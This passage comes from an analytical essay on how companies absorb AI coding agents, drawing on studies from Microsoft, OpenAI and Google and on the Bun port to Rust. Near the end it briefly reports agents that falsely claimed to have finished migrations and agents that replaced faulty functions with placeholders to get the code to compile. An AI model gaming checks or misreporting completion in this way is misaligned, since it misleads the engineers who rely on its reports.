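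Soon after the study period, Microsoft told most of its engineers that they would lose Claude Code, although staff liked the tool. The division responsible for Windows and Microsoft 365 had until the end of June to stop using it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*, which relays reporting by The Verge. The division's head, Rajesh Jha, said that Copilot CLI was "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub", but the deadline was also the end of Microsoft's financial year, and Windows Central suspects a cost motive. TechRadar's *Microsoft may discontinue Claude Code internally* says that engineers could still use Anthropic's models through Copilot CLI, so only the program around the models had to change.

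Meta seems to have done something similar. The Information reported that Meta's Claude Code users fell from about 60,000 to 30,000, and that Microsoft cut its planned spending of $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology by a third, according to Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*.

CASE tools went unused because staff did not take to them, whereas two companies steered staff away from a coding agent that many were using. A fall in the use of one agent can therefore reflect a purchasing decision, so a forecaster should not assume that the rollout failed.

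### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineering organisation to use AI to double its productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit its developers' spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and the estimates are based on the 564 developers who were active in at least three months.

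The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the month that developer first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI did not change. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early users already produced far more than their colleagues. Comparing output before and after June 2025 would have been little better, since some developers had started using AI months earlier and others months later.

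Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month before using AI and 26 afterwards, a rise of 30%. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use stays the same go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. The estimated effect is $1.3/1.1 \approx 1.18$, a gain of 18%. This is right only if the developer's output would also have risen 10% without AI. Developers' output was flat in the months before they started using AI, which supports the assumption but can't rule out that some developers also began working harder in the month they started.

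The company reached that level in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement coincided with only a small change. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more, to around 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and twice that level after nine.

Only part of the doubling can be credited to AI. In He and colleagues' main estimate, which removes everything that affected the whole company in a given month, developers' output at April 2026 levels of AI use was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. A simpler measure, the average gain over all months of AI use, ranges from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. The two methods that compare users only with developers who had not yet started using AI give results that are not statistically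 significant by the usual standard. The gain is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

The researchers found little sign that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features grew faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These findings don't show that the added code was worth having, and AI tends to write longer code for the same job.

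The gain was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. He and colleagues treat their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because few companies are this enthusiastic about AI or this relaxed about its cost.

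### Old code and overloaded reviewers

The company stored its code, the oldest of which dates from 2012, in over 1,000 separate repositories. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones. The difference between the two is statistically significant, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages and tools, so the age of the code may not be the cause of the difference.

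This shows that one company can have a fast rollout and a slow one at the same time, which matters for comparisons with earlier tools. Its developers had the same agents, budget and target in both kinds of repository. A company with mostly old code could have copied everything else about this rollout and gained little.

Code review changed even more than coding did. The company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by having people review less:

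- The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.
- The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share in which a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

Reviewers did not get faster. After the mandate, pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision than the same author's other pull requests of similar size. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge. Across all merged pull requests, the threshold for the slowest tenth peaked at about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026 because more changes skipped written human review.

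It is unclear whether this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and after AI-written changes, authors were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features. But these checks cover a short period and would miss many kinds of damage, such as code that nobody on the team understands. It is also hard to say whether reviewers approved changes silently because they had learned to trust the agents or because they had run out of time. Only the first reason would remove the lack of trust that causes delay in the original argument.

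### How much of the extra code reaches a release?

Review is one of several stages between writing code and getting it to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) measured how the gain changes from stage to stage, using public activity by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who took up an AI tool with similar developers from the same time a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

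The table shows how much each kind of tool raised activity 21–30 weeks after a developer started using it. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits code under the developer's supervision. A commit is a saved change to the code.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
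| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

In the headline result, AI raises commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. These totals add up separate estimates for autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a finished pull request. Autonomous agents add 34 points to the total for commits but nothing to the total for releases, because they can't release software and Demirer and colleagues therefore report no effect on releases for them. Without autonomous agents, the increase still drops steeply, from about 145% for commits to 30% for releases.

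The commit figures probably overstate what a typical company would gain. They average percentage changes across developers, so someone who made one commit a week counts as much as someone who made twenty. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Developers may also take up a new tool just before a busy period, in which case some of the increase would have happened anyway. When the researchers ran the same test on Docker, a popular non-AI tool, they found a lasting gain of 23%. Some of that may be a real benefit of Docker, but the result suggests how large the error could be.

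Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines material from the stage before with human work. If output at the previous stage is multiplied by $G_{s-1}$ and human work stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

$$G_s = \left[\theta\,G_{s-1}^{\,\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta$ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the material it receives, and $\sigma$ measures how easily extra material can substitute for human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are $\theta \approx 0.75$ and $\sigma \approx 0.25$, so $\rho = -3$. Doubling the code then raises output at the next three stages by 43%, 25% and 17%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the first of them by only 59%.

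The researchers call the model highly stylised, and it assumes the same two values at every stage. It also underpredicts the effect of interactive agents on files, commits and pull requests, probably because agents help directly with those stages as well as with writing code. The most important assumption for absorption is that human work stays the same. But a company can move people to the stage that is holding it back, or change what that stage requires. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Mert Demirer recommends smaller teams and more staff for merging, releasing and maintaining software. If companies make these changes, the gap between code and releases should narrow. The time they take to do so is a large part of the delay that the original argument predicts.

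### Practice or better models?

The gains at the company with the doubling target grew as developers used AI more, which looks like the learning curve that slowed CASE tools. But the models also improved over the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of experience from the effect of better models. When they added a fake model release dated August 2025 to their analysis, it appeared to have as large an effect as some real ones. The link between use and gains is also partly automatic, since a developer who produces more code with AI has also used it more.

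Demirer and colleagues think better models explain most of the growth they see. Among developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits fell at first, then held steady for months while they gained experience, and rose sharply only after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Developers who took up autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model did not change, showed no growth after the first spike. The autocomplete comparison is fairly weak evidence about agents, because accepting a suggested line takes much less learning than delegating a task. The Claude Code result is more persuasive, although the rise comes only at the end of the period studied.

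At Microsoft, the estimated gain didn't grow over four months, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out modest growth. Overall, the evidence slightly favors better models over practice as the source of the gains. The difference matters for a forecast because, if practice drives the gains, each company needs months of learning however capable the model is. A better model reaches every user at once, so if models drive the gains, most of what looks like slow absorption was time spent waiting for a tool that worked well enough, and forecasters should pay more attention to capability.

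### Months instead of years

Coding agents spread through peers, as earlier tools did, and created a backlog at the next stage, as FindBugs did at Google. The biggest difference is how soon gains appeared. Companies adopting CASE were advised to expect a loss for the first six months. At the company with the doubling target, developers produced more from the month they started using AI, and Microsoft's early users were ahead within four months. These figures could hide a bad first week or two, but not a six-month loss.

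Part of the reason may be that an engineer can try an agent on one task and do the next by hand, while a CASE tool often committed a team to using it for a whole project and following an unfamiliar method. Engineers also get practice much faster with a coding agent, because they can finish several tasks in a day.

The speed of adoption is less unusual. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from near zero before the mandate to about 90% in April 2026. Going from 10% to 90% therefore took at most about ten months. That is far faster than CASE or FindBugs, similar to the spread of Team Services inside Microsoft (roughly a year), and slower than the move of Windows to Git (about three months). However, Windows engineers had to switch, while developers at this company could choose when to start using AI and how much.

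Whether this company doubled its output in "months" also depends on the start date. GitHub launched the first Copilot in June 2022, so someone who counts all AI coding tools as one technology could say that the doubling took almost four years. Starting with agents in 2025 seems fairer, because interactive agents raised commits about three times as much as autocomplete did. But as with the earlier rollouts, the choice of start date changes how long the rollout appears to take, and it is much easier to make in hindsight.

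### Do merged pull requests measure absorption?

Merged pull requests are better evidence of absorption than counts of users, because a change has to pass some check before it is merged. But merging is a middle step between writing code and releasing it. In the GitHub data, interactive agents raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. If pull requests and releases were related in the same way at Microsoft, a 24% rise in merged pull requests would mean about 8% more releases. This is only a rough illustration, because Microsoft's products and public GitHub projects reach users in very different ways.

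Releases aren't a perfect measure either. Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. Developers may be releasing worse apps, or users may have no time for more of them. The second explanation has little to do with absorption, because a company can reorganise well around a tool and still make something that nobody needs.

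The count of merged pull requests also doesn't measure reorganisation. The company with the doubling target reorganised within ten months by handing much of its code review to AI, and managers who had written little code began to contribute more. That is surprisingly quick compared with the decades factories took to rearrange themselves around electric motors. But part of the change was dropping a step, which a company can do quickly and may later regret. By April 2026, about a third of the company's pull requests had no human reviewer, and those that were merged counted as much towards the target as ones a person had read carefully.

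## Does a company absorb a tool faster when it builds the tool itself?

Most companies buy their coding agents. When an agent keeps failing at some task, their engineers can complain to the vendor, work around the problem or wait for the next version. A researcher at an AI company can take the failure to the people who trained the model, who can look at it in the codebase where it happened, fix the tool that week and keep the example for training the next model. The researcher also gets new versions before the public does, usually without having to worry about the bill. And because researchers' job is to improve models, their successes improve their own assistants. If all of this holds, the learning, integration and loss of trust that slowed earlier rollouts should delay an AI company less, and the delay should shrink with each new version.

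### Knowledge that is costly to move

Research on innovation gives the argument reasonable support. In *Lead Users* (1986), Eric von Hippel of MIT argued that most potential users of fast-changing products lack the experience to say what they will need. He suggested that makers study "lead users", who already have a strong need that the rest of the market will have months or years later. Lead users often try to meet the need themselves, so they can supply designs as well as report problems. AI researchers fit this description well.

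Urban and von Hippel (1986) studied lead users of software for designing circuit boards. They developed product concepts from what these users told them, and a representative sample of users strongly preferred the concepts. This is evidence that lead users help makers build better products, but not that the lead users' own companies reorganise around those products any sooner.

The link to speed comes from later work on "sticky" information. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Some information is sticky because nobody has written it down or nobody knows which detail matters. For example, a physicist copying another laboratory's gravity-wave detector might fail because nobody mentioned that that laboratory's technician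 weighs down the glued parts with a copy of *Physical Review*.

Building a new tool usually takes two kinds of information that are hard to transfer, or "sticky". Users know what they need and how they work, while makers know what the technology can do. When the two groups are far apart, the work has to go back and forth between them as the user describes a need, the maker builds a prototype, and the user finds out what is wrong with it. Von Hippel describes a study he did with Marcie Tyre of 27 faults in machines that assembled circuit boards. Engineers travelled between the factory and the development laboratory about twice per fault on average, and up to seven times. Each trip took two to three hours by car.

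A company that builds its own tool can shorten each of these transfers, but the time saved depends on how much of the delay came from transferring knowledge. In 26 projects that moved technology between countries, David Teece found that transferring the know-how accounted for between 2% and 59% of the total cost, with an average of 19%. He measured costs, not time, and the projects had little in common with coding agents. Still, avoiding the entire average transfer cost would have saved only about a fifth of the total. A similar saving in time would be useful, but it wouldn't reduce a delay of years to weeks.

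Some knowledge about a tool also comes only from using it for a while. Von Hippel cites a jet engine whose maintenance cost fell to 30% of its original level after a decade because its users had learned how to maintain it. They would have needed that experience even if they had worked alongside the engine's designers.

Von Hippel also expects makers to respond to stickiness by giving users the means to solve their own problems. Coding agents allow this to an unusual degree, since any customer can write instructions for them in plain language. Customers can therefore apply some of the knowledge they once had to pass on to the vendor, and the maker's advantage is smaller than it would be for a tool that only its maker could change.

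### What earlier in-house tools already had

Google built Tricorder and Facebook built Zoncolan, so building the tool in-house is not a relevant difference between AI companies and the earlier cases. Zoncolan's rollout was still unfinished after more than two years, and that delay already reflects any time Facebook saved by employing the tool's makers. A forecaster who shortens such delays for AI companies because they build their own tools is counting the same advantage twice.

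A narrower claim is easier to defend, which is that AI researchers improve their own tool through their main work. A researcher who finds a better way to train models also improves the assistant that will help with the next experiment. Most of the engineers who saw Tricorder's warnings worked on other products, and their main work did little to improve Tricorder. Similarly, a Windows engineer who fixed a bug in Windows did not make Git faster. AI researchers both make the model and are among its heaviest users, which was not quite true of the engineers in any of the earlier rollouts.

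This feature mainly affects the tool's capability. It may be important because the evidence from ordinary companies slightly favours better models over practice as the source of their gains. It helps less when a pull request is waiting for a reviewer or an experiment is waiting for computing time. This part of the maker's lead also lasts only until the company releases the better model to customers.

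A company that trains a model on its own code can keep that model to itself for longer. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, a 2026 conference paper summarised in HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*, describes a model that Google engineers trained on about a trillion tokens (the small units of text that language models read and write) from Google's internal development work. The data included review comments with the code before and after each fix, internal documents, and the edits engineers made to repair failed builds.

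Google then ran a blind comparison with 29,000 of its developers. They needed 23.1% fewer exchanges to finish a task with the customised model than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general model. The share of AI-written lines that survived unchanged for 14 days was 16.8% higher. This is the cleanest measurement of the advantage a company gets from building its own tool, and the advantage is moderate. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, so part of the gain may disappear against a newer general model.

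### OpenAI's use of its own agent

The most detailed figures on how a company uses an agent it built come from OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how three groups used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which people also use for documents, data analysis and other office work. The figures below are for June 2026.

| Group | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
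|---|---|---|
| OpenAI workers | Almost all | 99.8% |
| Users on business accounts elsewhere | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| Users on personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |

The middle column is a share of the people who used either Codex or ChatGPT, and one use in 28 days is enough to count. The last column is Codex's share of all the tokens that the two products generated for a group. So 99.8% means that OpenAI's workers have almost stopped using ChatGPT for anything that takes many tokens, not that Codex does 99.8% of the work at OpenAI.

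The last column is also a poor measure of how many people have switched, because agents generate far more text than chatbots do. Suppose nine people generate 1,000 tokens each in ChatGPT and a tenth generates 100,000 in Codex. Codex then generates 92% of the tokens, though only one person in ten uses it. The pattern is similar among engineers on business accounts outside OpenAI. Codex generates 88.3% of their combined tokens, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's.

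The same correction matters much less inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex's share is over 85% for the average worker there and 99% for the average engineer. The gap between OpenAI and other companies is therefore real and isn't due only to OpenAI employing more engineers.

Use also became much heavier. According to OpenAI, its median researcher generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, counting Codex and ChatGPT together. The figure was 27 times for engineers and 13 times for legal staff. The researchers certainly did not produce 56 times as much research, because tokens measure only how much the models wrote. Switching from a chatbot to an agent raises the count even if the person gets the same result, and so does an agent that spends all night on a failed approach.

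Some other measures come closer to absorption because they show people changing how they work. At some point during one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once. Only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time that week, compared with about two thirds of users on business accounts elsewhere. Among those at OpenAI, 96.2% used at least one "skill", a reusable set of instructions for a recurring task, compared with 30.4% on business accounts. Even so, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for only 2.5 hours on the day Johnston and colleagues measured.

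### How much of OpenAI's lead comes from making the tool?

Building Codex was not enough to get OpenAI's staff to use it at once. OpenAI released the first version in April 2025, and through August the average worker there still generated less than 10% of their tokens with it. OpenAI says adoption grew along with Codex's capabilities, which fits the threshold pattern from static analysis.

Adoption was fast after that. By December 2025, the average OpenAI engineer did most of their work with Codex rather than ChatGPT, and Johnston and colleagues put the share above 90% by March 2026. On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 90% in three months means a 10–90% time of about six months, or somewhat longer if engineers passed 50% before December. The company with the doubling target, which did not make its agents, took at most ten months on a different measure, the share of pull requests labelled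 as AI-written. OpenAI's speed therefore looks less exceptional than the gap between 99.8% and 63.3% suggests.

OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters are an even better comparison. They didn't build Codex, and in January 2026 they barely used it. By early April it accounted for about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. They started later than the engineers but switched faster. Having built the tool can't explain that, although help from colleagues who built it might. By then Codex was also more capable, and OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting regular feedback to get every department to use it.

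Several other things set OpenAI apart, and most of them don't require a company to make its own agent:

- **Usage is free to staff.** OpenAI sets no limit on how much its workers use AI. A customer can do the same if it is willing to pay, as the company with the doubling target did.
- **Staff know the models.** OpenAI hires people who already work with the latest models. Ordinary companies would find this harder to copy, but it would help with a competitor's agent too.
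- **Managers expect it.** Google and Meta also push their engineers to use AI. Google has tied AI use to performance reviews in some cases, according to Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Meta wanted 65% of the engineers in some teams to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026.
- **Staff have less choice of product.** Someone at another company who uses ChatGPT for email and Claude Code for programming counts as a person who doesn't use an agent. OpenAI's staff presumably do this much less, so the figures exaggerate the gap in the use of agents generally.

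Johnston and colleagues don't separate these causes, and probably couldn't with usage logs alone. They call OpenAI an "unusually favorable environment" and say it does not represent the typical organisation. They also have an interest in the result, because OpenAI sells Codex, four of the six authors are on its staff, and the other two worked on the paper as paid contractors.

The paper does support a rough upper limit on how much building the tool sped up adoption. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI's use in the second half of 2025 looked quite similar to outside organisations' use in June 2026, when they were writing. That puts OpenAI about six to eleven months ahead. If free usage, staff, training and management pressure account for half of that lead, which is only a guess, building the tool sped up adoption by three to six months. It could have sped up absorption by more, but these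 data can't show that.

### The dispute over Google

Google also makes its own models and agents, but people disagree about how much its engineers use them. On April 13, 2026, Steve Yegge, a former Google programmer, posted that Google's engineers were adopting AI in the same pattern as those at the tractor company John Deere. He wrote that about 20% were heavy users of agents, 20% refused to use them, and 60% still used chat tools or AI code editors such as Cursor. He attributed the claim to a friend who had been a technical director at Google for about 20 years. Willison (2026) reproduced the post and two replies from Google.

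Addy Osmani, replying on Google's behalf, wrote that more than 40,000 software engineers there used agentic coding every week and that staff had access to agents, custom models and other systems. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, called Yegge's post "completely false and just pure clickbait". A week later, Yegge said that Google employees from several parts of the company had contacted him anonymously and broadly confirmed what he had written.

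None of this is strong evidence. Yegge's percentages come from one unnamed friend. In a talk published by IT Revolution, he credits the comparison entirely to that friend and qualifies it with "as far as I can tell". Apart from those defending the company, people who agreed with the post had more reason to write to him than people who didn't. Osmani's number presumably comes from internal records, but he gave no total to compare it with and did not define weekly use.

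The two claims may be compatible. Suppose Google has 50,000 software engineers and Yegge's percentages are right. Then 10,000 refuse to use agents and 40,000 don't. If everyone in the 60% group mostly uses chat but gives an agent one small task a week, Osmani's 40,000 is also correct. His "over 40,000" would contradict the claim that a fifth refuse if Google had fewer than 50,000 engineers, but it would be consistent with many engineers refusing if Google had far more.

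Weekly use therefore can't settle the dispute, which is about how heavily people use agents. At Microsoft, engineers' output rose much more in weeks of daily use than in weeks when they used an agent on three days. A weekly count would treat both the same, along with a week in which somebody opened the agent once and closed it. The share of engineers who use agents on most working days would be much more informative, and so would the share of merged changes that agents mostly wrote.

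Nine days after Yegge's post, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI now generated 75% of Google's new code, which engineers then approved, up from 50% the previous autumn (The Indian Express, *75% Google code now AI-generated, says Sundar Pichai*). In October 2024 the company had put the share at about a quarter. The 75% figure doesn't refute Yegge either, because code from autocomplete or a chat window might count as AI-generated. Pichai also said that agents and engineers had finished a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes such time claims as "pretty impossible to fact-check".

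Taken at face value, Pichai's figures imply a slow rollout. Google took 18 months to go from 25% to 75%. On a logistic curve, going from 10% to 90% takes twice as long, or about three years. That is several times slower than at OpenAI or at the company with the doubling target. The comparison is loose, because Google's series begins before agents were useful and counts the code itself rather than pull requests that AI helped write. Still, it doesn't support the idea that companies that build a tool always absorb it quickly.

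### Traces in public code

Outsiders can check a small part of each company's work. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 active public projects on GitHub for signs of coding agents as of February 21, 2026. For its figures by organisation, it looked for files that configure or instruct an agent, and for project settings that keep such files out of the public code.

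| Organisation | Projects | Share with traces of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Automattic | 65 | 35.38% |
| Microsoft | 938 | 25.80% |
| Nvidia | 107 | 15.89% |
| Meta | 108 | 14.81% |
| Amazon | 416 | 12.74% |
| Google | 629 | 9.86% |
| HashiCorp | 132 | 2.27% |
| All projects in the study | 128,018 | 12.08% |

Microsoft fits the idea that companies adopt early the kind of tool they make. It was the only large organisation with much adoption by January 2025, and Robbes and colleagues note its obvious interest in using its own product, GitHub Copilot. But Google, which also makes an agent, is slightly below the overall adoption rate, and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, is well above Microsoft.

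Google's position is weak evidence. Of its 629 projects, 62 showed traces, compared with the 76 expected at the overall rate. Older projects also adopt agents less often, at about 8% for the oldest tenth of projects and 26% for the youngest. Developers can hide the traces, and the study covers only public code, while most of the code that matters to Google's products and research is private. We can therefore learn little about the 40,000 engineers from this study. The figures mainly show that adoption varies widely between organisations for reasons other than who made the agent.

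### When the in-house tool is behind

Google's case also suggests a drawback of building tools in-house. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported, according to Business Today's *Google engineers turn to Anthropic's Claude Code amid internal challenges*, that Google had spread its coding products across several tools with different names, which confused staff and slowed them down. Some DeepMind employees had permission to use Claude, which they considered better for coding, although Google otherwise prohibited outside tools. Google replied that it had seen "tremendous adoption" of its internal tools, and it was planning to combine them into a single system around Antigravity, its platform for coding agents.

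Yegge's explanation was that Gemini had never been good enough at coding to win over Google's engineers, and that a long hiring freeze had kept out newcomers who could have told them what they were missing. The hiring explanation is speculation, but it would fit the Microsoft finding that engineers mostly adopt agents after their colleagues do.

The concern about quality has more support. In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger models. Infobae's *Por qué Google permitirá que sus empleados usen Claude después de negarse* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Google gave engineers across the company access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in September. They can use it only inside Antigravity and up to a personal quota, and Google says Gemini remains its main model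 for internal development. Engineers had been frustrated because the company wanted them to show that AI was making them more productive but denied them the tools they thought worked best.

Amazon has also widened its employees' access to Claude and Codex, according to KultureGeek's *Google ouvre les portes de Claude Opus à ses ingénieurs*. Earlier in the year, Microsoft and Meta instead steered staff from Claude Code towards in-house agents. A company that sells an agent has reasons to keep its engineers on it even if a competitor's is better, such as cost, feedback and the embarrassment of paying a rival. So building its own tool can speed up a company's rollout while the tool is among the best available, but slow it down when the tool falls behind.

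A company that doesn't build its own models doesn't have this conflict. It could start using Claude Code when Anthropic released it in February 2025, and switch if something better came along. Google builds its own models, and most of its engineers waited about a year and a half for access to a Claude model.

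## Do agents adapt to a codebase, or must people adapt the codebase to them?

Companies often had to adapt to older developer tools. CASE tools came with a design method that staff had to learn, and Microsoft spent about a year building a layer beneath Git before Windows engineers could use it. A coding agent requires much less adaptation. It takes instructions in plain English, searches the codebase, reads the documentation, makes a change, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. If agents can adapt to whatever code a company has, they should remove much of the learning and integration that slowed earlier rollouts.

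### One task, step by step

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to record an extra measurement during training, but another team owns the training code. Without an agent, she might spend a day or two finding the right files, learning the team's conventions and asking colleagues why the program crashes. The table shows how an agent changes each step.

| Step | What the agent takes over | What people still have to do |
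|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant code | Searching and reading files | Mention plans and past decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Follow the team's conventions | Copying the patterns in nearby code | Write down any rules the code doesn't show |
| Make the change | Writing the code | Decide exactly what to measure |
| Check the change | Running tests and repairing failures | Supply missing tests and fix ones that were already failing |
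| Try it in a short training run | Starting the run and reading the logs | Grant access and computing time |
| Get it merged | Answering routine review comments | Decide whether the change is safe for other teams |

The agent removes most of the effort of looking things up, but it helps much less with facts that aren't in the codebase or decisions that belong to somebody else.

Agents also learn a codebase differently from people. A new employee learns the code once and remembers most of it. An agent usually starts each session with only what its model learned in training and the limited amount of text it can load at once. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account of a project at OpenAI, points out that knowledge in chat threads or people's heads effectively doesn't exist for an agent. To make this knowledge available, people at the company have to write it down where the agent will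 find it or train a model on the company's code and documents.

### Google's code migrations

The best evidence that agents can handle old code comes from migrations, which update a codebase to a new library, format or framework. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Google's advertising business, whose codebase has over 500 million lines. The code stored the ID numbers of users, merchants and campaigns in a 32-bit format, which can't hold numbers above about 2.1 billion, so Google had to find and change every piece of code that assumed this limit. Engineers had earlier done this by hand for a single type of ID, which took around two years.

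*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer system. Every night, the system used an index of Google's code to find references to an ID, including indirect ones up to five steps away. A version of Gemini trained on Google's code then rewrote the files that seemed to need it. The system discarded any rewrite that failed to compile or broke a test. An engineer checked the rest and sent them to the teams that owned the code.

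Over twelve months, three engineers used the system to migrate 39 types of ID through 595 code changes. The model wrote 36% of the changes alone, engineers edited its drafts for another 38%, and they wrote the remaining 26% by hand. The engineers estimated that each migration, including review, took half as long as before. But nobody timed the work, and the same engineers had helped shape the system through their feedback.

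Several of the costs in the right-hand column of the table turned up in this project:

- The engineers needed practice with the system, so they began with small migrations and did more of the editing by hand.
- If a test was already failing for an unrelated reason, the system rejected good changes until the code's owners fixed it.
- The changes needed 306 reviewers from 149 teams.
- Two types of ID, which accounted for nearly half of all the edits, had to go into production slowly so that teams could watch for faults. The system gave no help with this.

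Code review also limited the speed of another migration, in which Google updated 5,359 test files in three months. About 87% of the AI-written code was committed unchanged, but Google capped how many changes it generated each week because reviewers couldn't keep up.

Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues say that language models also let Google finish migrations that had stalled for years. Measures of time saved miss this benefit, because the alternative was to leave the old code in place.

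As with static analysis at Google, tool builders did most of the adapting so that ordinary engineers didn't have to. For each kind of migration, somebody had to write instructions for the model, work out how to find the right files, and choose the checks. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues describe training engineers to do this as a hidden cost of using AI so widely.

By 2026 Google had handed more of that preparation to AI. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google used AI agents to move machine-learning models from TensorFlow, an older framework, to JAX, which Google now prefers. The code for these models is closer to what AI researchers write. One agent plans the migration, another hands out the steps in small groups, and a third writes the code. The paper reports that migrations went 6.4 to 8 times as fast.

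General-purpose agents had often done this job badly. In early tests, the model called functions that didn't exist and wrote in an inconsistent style, and agents working alone lost track of long tasks or wrongly claimed to have finished them. The team's fixes included "playbooks", files that explain Google's tools, its style rules and the differences between the two frameworks. For YouTube's models, Gemini drafted a playbook from just two completed migrations, under an engineer's supervision. The agents still needed an explanation of the codebase, but another AI system could write most of it.

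AI is better suited to migrations than to most other software work. The old code already shows what the new code should do, so engineers don't have to decide what to build.

### The Bun port

In May 2026 one engineer supervised a much bigger migration, that of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Claude Code depends on Bun, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Claude ported all 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

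Estimates of how long a rewrite will take are often too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that while some engineers rewrite a program, others keep adding features to the old version, and those features then need rewriting too. A rewrite expected to take nine months can take more than two years. An 11-day port largely avoids this problem because the old version has little time to change.

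Sumner prepared carefully before letting Claude loose on the whole codebase:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide.
2. Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust needs to know and Zig doesn't. Other copies of Claude checked the answers.
3. He tried the process on 3 files before running it on all 1,448.
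4. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it and at least two others looked for faults.
5. Claude worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and then through the failing tests until none were left.

Sumner twice corrected the agents by changing their instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Within about two minutes of starting the full run, the agents were disrupting each other's work with Git commands, so he banned those commands. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced faulty functions with placeholders, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

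The port also depended on Bun's unusually good tests. They make over a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they work the same way whichever language Bun is written in. The agents could therefore check for themselves whether the new version behaved like the old one. Even so, the tests missed 19 known bugs that the port introduced, which the team has since fixed.

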